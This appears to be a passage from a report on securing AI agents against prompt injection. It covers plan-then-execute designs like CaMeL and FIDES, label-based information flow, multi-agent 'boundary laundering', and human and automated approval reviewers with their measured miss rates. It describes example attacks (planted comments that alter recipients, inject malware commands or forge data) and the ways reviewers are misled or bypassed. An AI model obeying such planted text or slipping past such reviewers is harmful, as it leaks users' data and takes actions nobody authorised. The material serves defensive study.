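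## Can a program keep untrusted text from choosing the actions?

Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read is a blunt measure, because reading a single forum page can leave the assistant unable to use email or files afterwards. The alternative is to decide, before the assistant reads any untrusted text, which tool calls it may make. Web pages can then supply values for those calls, such as the wording of a fix, but can't add new calls. Parameterised queries protect databases similarly.

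### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison proposed a version of this idea that is now known as the dual-model pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes work between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address on a web page, the orchestrator stores the address under a name such as VAR and shows the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can request that an email be sent to VAR, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it sends the message.

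A hostile page may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, and the model with the tools never reads that text. The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

Hiding the text is not enough, because the page can still supply the recipient of an email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant reads a chat channel, has a quarantined model extract Bob's address from the messages, and sends a note about a meeting to that address. A stranger who posts in the channel can't add a step to this plan, but may be able to replace Bob's address with their own. A secure design therefore has to protect both the sequence of calls (the control flow) and the values that go into them (the data flow).

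### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system from Google DeepMind, adds this second protection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to find a fix for an error and email it to a colleague, Sam, whose address is in the request. In simplified form, CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

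1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
results = search(error_message)
fix = ask_reader("What fix do these pages suggest?", results)
send_email(to="sam@example.com", body=fix)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It sends the query and stores the search results in the variable `results`, which the privileged model never sees.
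3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the results to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer in `fix`.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address comes from the user, while `fix` comes from the web, and any value computed from `fix` inherits its label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from the user.

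A hostile comment in the search results can change the contents of `fix` but can't add a line to the program. If the program contains a branch, such as "if the pages mention an upgrade, look up the newest version", the comment may influence which branch runs, but the privileged model wrote all the branches in advance.

The labels matter more if the plan also reads the programmer's configuration file and passes it to the quarantined model along with the web pages. The comment could then cause that model to copy a password from the file into `fix`. But `fix` would inherit the file's list of permitted readers, and a suitable policy would block the email if Sam were not on the list. If Sam were on it, the password would go to someone allowed to see it, not the attacker. The same kind of check could stop the plan from putting a line of the file into a search query, since the search provider isn't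 on the list.

### How much work still gets done

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL, with its security guarantee in place, solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

Other teams have found that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL using GPT-4.1 with the security policies on. An average of 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 37.0 percent of users' tasks while under attack. Progent, a system that lets a language model adjust an agent's permissions as it works, completed 70.2 percent of tasks but allowed 5.4 percent of attacks to succeed. Both papers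 present systems that compete with CaMeL, and differences in models and set-up may partly explain its lower completion rates. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that CaMeL reduces task completion by only seven percentage points.

The security figures also depend on which parts of CaMeL are enabled. *MetaPI* (2026) used the default policy engine, which allows every tool call, so the only protection in that test was the separation of planning and execution. An operator who installed CaMeL without writing policies would get the same partial protection. An attacker couldn't add an email to the plan, but could change the recipient whenever the plan took the address from a web page.

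An attacker who forges data may do better than one who plants commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that forged-data attacks succeeded 23.1 percent of the time against CaMeL's normal mode. The paper describes an implementation bug that may have affected the results, so the figure may not apply to CaMeL's design. The result still shows why counting how many planted commands fail does not fully test a system that lets untrusted text supply values.

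### Labels that combine

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in FIDES, a planner from Microsoft. FIDES gives each value an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have tampered with it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When a program or model derives a new value from two others, the new value takes the less trusted integrity label and only the readers that both inputs allow. Write a label as (i, R), where i is 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, and R is the set of permitted readers. The combined label is

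(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Suppose a configuration file is trusted, and only the programmer and Sam may read it. A forum page is untrusted, but everyone may read it. A suggested fix based on both inherits both restrictions, so it is untrusted and only the programmer and Sam may read it. This rule is cautious, since the fix might not contain anything from the file, but nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's answer.

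FIDES uses these labels for two kinds of check. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the values that matter are trusted. It allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An operator can require both checks for the same tool, or apply them to particular values. For example, an operator might require a message's recipient to be trusted but accept text from the web in its body.

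The rule also applies to the planning model's own context. If the model reads a forum page directly, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES will block most consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it would make the context less trusted. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can open a variable and revise its plan, but FIDES will then block most consequential actions.

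It can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and allow only a yes or no answer. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page while rejecting a paragraph. As with the package tool that returns three numbers, the attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't send an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. The middle columns show the share of tasks each planner completed without an attack. The last column counts successful attacks after the researchers corrected AgentDojo's scoring by hand.

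| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack for both planners. Hiding text in variables let FIDES complete 50 percent of tasks on average, compared with 42 percent for the ordinary agent under the same checks. The undefended agent completed 84 percent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap by raising FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent, because it used the variables better. Some of the remaining failures were by design, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

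*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of comparison is unfair to secure agents. The undefended agent may take any action without approval, while the secure agent fails a task whenever it reaches an action the policy doesn't allow. In practice, the secure agent could ask a person for approval at that point, but it would then save work only on the tasks it completes without asking.

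FIDES tracks values that move from one place to another, but it doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choices. For example, an observer could infer private information from which of several public pages the agent opens. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private.

### Simpler patterns

Some assistants don't need an interpreter and a system of labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

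| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any results | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | The answer about that document |
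| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | The values |
| Code then execute | The model writes the plan as a program, as in CaMeL | The values |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Whatever else remains in the context |

The first pattern suits a customer service menu but is no use to an assistant that has to base its answers on what it finds. The last mainly protects against hostile text in the user's own prompt, which the user may have unknowingly pasted from a website.

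Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding assistant that reads online documentation. In their safest design, a quarantined model converts each page into a strict description of the software's functions, with names limited to a set length, such as 30 characters. This conversion probably removes any planted instruction, but it also removes most explanations and examples, one of which probably contains the fix the programmer needs.

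"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends building assistants for specific jobs. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models.

### What a poisoned page can still do

Suppose the forum comment in the programmer's search results contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to copy an outside address on the email to Sam. Under CaMeL's plan, the quarantined model may follow it and write "also send this to" the attacker's address, but those words go into the body of the email. The interpreter sends the email only to Sam, because the program lists no other recipient.

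A fixed plan is one of the few defences that work as well against a hostile search provider as against someone commenting on a page. Even if the provider wrote all ten results, it couldn't add a recipient. But it would still see the query. Costa and colleagues treat the user's message as public unless the operator labels it otherwise, so a password inside a pasted error message could go out with the search.

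The design also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. The planning model reads those descriptions before it writes the plan, so a malicious server could use one to influence the plan. For example, the planner would receive the description of Willison's "add" tool as trusted text, even though it contains a request for the contents of a private file.

The attacker can still influence the body of the email. The comment can replace the correct fix with a command that installs malware, and Sam will receive it from the programmer's own account. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, a 2026 paper on a similar system called TACIT, reports a harmless example of the same problem. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted recommendation to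 the user. This was the only attack that AgentDojo counted as successful against TACIT, whose policy lets public reviews reach the user.

The danger is greater when the programmer runs the suggested fix. If the assistant tried to run it, a policy could block the call because the command came from the web. But the labels no longer apply once the programmer copies the command into a terminal. The malware then runs with the programmer's permissions, so it can read the password file, contact the attacker's server and delete folders. A false answer can therefore cause the leak and the hijacked action that the system was built to prevent.

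A coding assistant can make this mistake easier to make. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant can add a line of code that requires a malicious package, without downloading the package itself. The programmer may then install it when the program fails to run.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe a similar case in which a bug report tells readers to reproduce the problem by downloading and immediately running a script. The step looks relevant to the task, and human developers follow such instructions too. Xiang and colleagues think a system can't settle such cases from the sequence of tool calls alone, and may need a person's judgement or a company rule.

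An operator could forbid untrusted values from reaching the final answer, but a search assistant would then have almost nothing to report. It is more practical to keep the label on those values and display it with the answer. The programmer can then see that a command came from an anonymous comment, though this helps only if they check the command.

### When one agent instructs another

In a large research task, one agent may divide up the work and others carry it out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the whole system.

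In their demonstration, a user asks an agent to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The agent gets the details from a second agent with access to a database, summarises them, and tells a third agent to send the summary. An attacker has planted a command in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the command as untrusted data. But the first agent pastes the summary, which includes the command, into its instruction to the third agent, which treats the whole instruction as a trusted user request. The third agent's planning model reads the command and adds the email to its plan.

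Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The flaw therefore rarely appeared in the benchmark, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

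The same problem can arise outside a single company's system. If Sam's assistant trusts the programmer's email because it came from a colleague, a command from the forum comment could still reach a planning model.

### Research that changes course

The main objection to a fixed plan is that research seldom follows one. The programmer's assistant might search for the error message, learn that the cause is a conflict between two packages, and then need to search for the second package by name. The privileged model couldn't have put that name in the plan, and may not have known that a second search would be needed.

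Xiang and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, in which an agent plans to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new address and returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address and change its plan, while an agent with a strictly fixed plan would repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each repair changes the results of the next test.

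AgentDojo may understate this problem. Xiang and colleagues cite a count in which only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan or policy. Costa and colleagues count all tasks in which the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return, a broader category that includes about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5 percent of the office tasks. A benchmark of open-ended web research would presumably contain far more such tasks.

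One reply is that a planner can write checks and branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested this approach on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that a single plan could handle many tasks that seemed to require constant adjustment. Dependence on data was still the main limit, and many of the benchmark's tasks didn't depend on data. Xiang and colleagues add that nobody can list every possible failure in advance, and that an attacker may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

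CaMeLoT lets the planner repair its plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a mathematical model and checks every route through it. If a route breaks a rule, for example by isolating a computer from the network before anyone has approved the step, the planner gets a description of the problem and can fix it. Because these repairs happen before any untrusted text arrives, they are safe, but they can't help an assistant adapt its plan to something new it learns from a page.

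Flexible labels suit research better than a fixed program does. Under FIDES's rules, an assistant that has read only public pages can keep searching and moving from page to page as freely as an ordinary agent. Its context is untrusted, but its queries contain nothing secret. The rules start to restrict it when it needs to read private files or take a consequential action. An operator could therefore give the open-ended part of the job to an agent that has only public information and search tools, then pass its report as an untrusted value to a planner that never reads it.

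This arrangement protects the programmer's files and email, but an attacker can still decide what the assistant learns without violating any permissions. Neither of FIDES's checks would have stopped agenda seeding, the attack in which Luo and colleagues steered agents with a made-up measure, because every query was public and relevant to the task. Only nine of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed examined the planning stage.

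Fixing the research plan in advance would limit this influence, but the model would miss useful discoveries along with planted ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's objection about emailed approvals also applies to isolation, which blocks real approvals along with forged ones.

### Letting the plan change safely

Xiang and colleagues propose a design that lets agents revise their plans under supervision. One model drafts the plan and a policy on what the agent may do, and a second component must approve both. When a tool returns something unexpected, the planner proposes a change. A language model then judges the change using only a structured record, such as the current plan and the proposed new step, without reading the web page that prompted it. This gives an attacker less room to influence the judgement.

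They also suggest having a model write a check before each page arrives. If the search is for a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from the matching table cell. A planted paragraph would then have no effect, but a false number in that cell would still get through.

These proposals have no measured results. They seem better suited to catching a changed web address than to protecting research. A judge who sees only "search for this power station's stability index" would probably approve the step because it fits the task, without knowing that an attacker had invented the index.

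Kolluri and colleagues tested a different way to adapt with PRUDENTIA, an agent that builds on FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening untrusted text until it needs to. When it does need to, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten actions.

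On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks that never require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. A single endorsement is convenient but risky, because a user who overlooks a hostile line in the email gives it the same authority as the rest.

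The results for all these designs come from benchmarks, and the agents people use today mostly handle the problem differently. According to Kolluri and colleagues, products such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot rely on people to confirm consequential actions. For example, Copilot's chat tool in the editor Visual Studio Code lets the model make read-only calls by itself and asks the user to approve the rest.

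## Does reviewing each call make searching safe?

When an assistant asks for approval, the program that executes tool calls pauses, shows the proposed call to a person or a second model, and runs it only if the reviewer approves. This suits research better than a fixed plan because nobody has to predict the calls in advance. But it protects the user only if the reviewer can recognise a bad call.

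### Four things to review

A reviewer can check a search at four points. The table shows what each check can prevent.

| What the reviewer checks | Hijacked action | Leaked data | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query, before it leaves | No | Only if the query itself contains private data | No |
| The results, before the model reads them | If the reviewer spots a planted instruction | If the reviewer spots a planted instruction | If the reviewer knows the claim is false |
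| The action the model proposes next | Yes | Yes, if the review covers every outgoing call | Only if the false claim leads to a call |
| The final answer | No, the action has already happened | Only leaks through links or images in the answer | If the reviewer can check the claim |

Suppose the programmer's assistant asks permission to search for the exact text of an error message. The query contains nothing private, so it is safe to send, and the programmer reasonably approves it. But nobody has seen the results yet, and the top one could be the official documentation or a forum thread with a hostile comment. The approval therefore doesn't show that the results are safe to read.

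A person could read the search results before the model does, but that would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so the filters described earlier usually screen them instead. Human review works better on the actions the model proposes, because the reviewer can stop a harmful call before it runs.

### What the reviewer needs to know

To judge a call, a reviewer needs to know the action, its arguments, what the user asked for, and which untrusted text influenced the call. Suppose the programmer also lets the assistant run commands, subject to approval, and it proposes installing version 2.29 of a package. Programmers often fix errors by installing a different version, so the command fits the request.

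The programmer should probably approve the call if the version number came from the maintainers' release notes, but if it came from an anonymous comment, they should first check whether 2.29 has a known security hole. The action, arguments and request are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who knows only those must approve both or refuse both. Origin labels like those in CaMeL and FIDES could show the reviewer where the number came from.

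The origin of a call matters most when the call looks like part of the task, as in many of the adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues collected, and less when the call is an email sending the password file to a stranger.

A reviewer may also not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands, not their effects on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

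Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how much it helps to show the reviewer those effects. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives a second model a short report of what happened, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command triggers hidden code that deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code.

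| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the reviewer couldn't see a call's effects, more context made it more suspicious but no better at telling the twins apart. Once it could see them, the rest of the conversation didn't help. The tests involved damage to files and included no attacker who had adapted to Caper.

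A trial run is also less useful for the calls that matter most in search. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a sent email or query, so it disables the network during the trial and reports only that the command tried to connect. The command, description or report of effects that a reviewer sees can also be misleading.

### How people review

Users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, and an attentive reviewer would approve those too, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*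 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

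Fatigue may explain that decline, but it doesn't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than the programmer would. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most approval prompts with automated review.

People did better in a shorter study with no software developers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people to approve or deny each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed in a day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6 percent of those. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work document.

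No attacker was involved, and the assistant made all seven requests on its own initiative. Participants also saw many out-of-bounds requests in a short session, so they had more reason to pay attention than someone who sees one bad request among hundreds.

Yan let another 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds requests that reached them. The group blocked only about 40 percent of all out-of-bounds actions.

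Developers report being least careful with the kind of call that search depends on. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. Thirty-six percent said they often approved access to the internet, outside services and connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type. The share for reading passwords and other sensitive files was 21 percent.

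Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Knowing about past security or privacy problems with agents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one, 70 percent had this habit, compared with 43 percent of those who did not. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the data can't show what caused the difference.

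Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

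Some programming tools ask once whether the developer trusts a whole project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security in October 2026 (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*) that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that in practice the prompt gives the user "zero protection". Weizman has an interest here, because Anthropic and Microsoft had cited this prompt when they declined his company's vulnerability reports. But his explanation is plausible, since a developer who needs to get work done has little reason to refuse.

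### A second model as reviewer

In auto mode, Claude Code sends consequential calls to a second model for review. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers.

The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the results of earlier calls so that text from a hostile page can't reach the reviewer directly, and withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the agent's stored credentials to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer hasn't seen the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for this.

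However, the reviewer can't check where the agent got its information. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. In the programmer's case, the reviewer would receive the request to fix an error and the command to install version 2.29, but not the comment that recommended it. A short label could identify the version number's source as a forum comment without showing the reviewer the comment's text.

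The review has two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If it flags a call, the model examines the call again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Calls beyond what the user authorised, missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
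| Attempts to send data out, missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the call as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

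OpenAI's reviewer for Codex examines only requests to act outside a sandbox. It receives the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. On synthetic tests, it missed 9.7 percent of calls that went too far and 0.7 percent of calls, prompted by planted instructions, to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including deletion and data tampering raised the second rate to 9.8 percent, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses too minor to block. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

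Outside researchers found far higher error rates when the user's request was vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete build files. The sessions produced 253 actions, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. BestHub reports that auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly stopped 19.8 percent of the rest. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewing model, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly stopped 31.9 percent of the others.

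No attacker was involved here either, so these figures are better evidence of how well the reviewer judges consent than of how well it resists planted instructions. They also come from an early version. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12 to 7 percent.

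A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each repeated ten times.

| Agent | Attack success without review | Attack success with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is mostly evidence about the Claude models, because so few attacks succeeded in the first place that the reviewer and the other safeguards in auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex row gives a better idea of what review can add, since review cut successful attacks there by more than two-thirds. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, not on the systems it tested, so an attacker who studied either reviewer might do better. Willison wants more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic has solved the problem.

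### Ten hostile calls among 10,000

A reviewer's error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how rare hostile calls are. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 10,000 calls are hostile, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. It would stop 9 hostile calls and about 100 harmless ones.

missed = 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The reviewer stops about 109 calls, only nine of them hostile. Someone who investigated every alarm would find that 11 out of 12 were false and might stop taking them seriously. If people judged these alarms as poorly as Anthropic's testers judged their prompts, they would refuse only about one of the nine hostile calls. People would probably pay more attention to an alarm than to a routine prompt, but the risk that they would approve hostile calls is still a reason for the program to refuse stopped calls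 by default.

Automatic refusal also makes false alarms less disruptive. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. A person must step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limit also stops a hijacked agent from trying variations indefinitely.

Applying auto mode's published rates to the same 10,000 calls shows that the balance can shift. Auto mode's miss rates come from calls that exceeded the user's authority, not from attacks.

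| Reviewer | Hostile calls missed, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 100 |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode with ambiguous requests | 8.1 | 1,978 |

These are averages, and the misses may not be spread evenly. If one forum comment caused all ten hostile calls, the calls would resemble one another, so a reviewer that missed the first would probably miss most of the others.

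### Which calls deserve review

Reviewing fewer calls reduces false alarms without increasing misses, as long as the hostile calls are among those reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

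If all ten hostile calls in the earlier example were among 720 reviewed calls, the reviewer would still miss one but would raise only about seven false alarms instead of 100. A hostile call outside that group would run unchecked. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewing model. Auto mode lets many read-only tools and edits inside the project proceed without review.

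The calls that most deserve review are those that the user can't undo, that send something out, or that cost money. For the programmer's assistant, the choice might look like this:

| Call | Review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a public error message | No | The query reveals little, and approving it says nothing about the results |
| Search or fetch a page after reading a private file | Yes | The query or address could carry the file's contents |
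| Read the configuration file the programmer named | No | The programmer asked for it |
| Read the password file | Yes | The task doesn't need it, and a leak would |
| Send an email | Yes | It goes out and nobody can recall it |
| Install a package or buy a licence | Yes | It may run a stranger's code or cost money |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar approval rule in a system for running scientific computations with AI agents. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a computation or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a write could change their own permissions. Allowing all read-only actions makes sense for local logs, but not for web pages, because the address an agent requests can carry data out.

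An approval request should also be one that a person will think about. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want a different solution rather than because they notice a danger, but they do seem to read them. The programmer might therefore do better to review one finished email, with its recipients and the source of its advice, than to approve each step that led to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

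None of these choices prevents a false answer that leads to no further call, such as the advice to turn off the certificate check. Only the programmer then reviews that advice. A second model could check it, but would have to rely on the same pages or on what it already knows about an obscure error.
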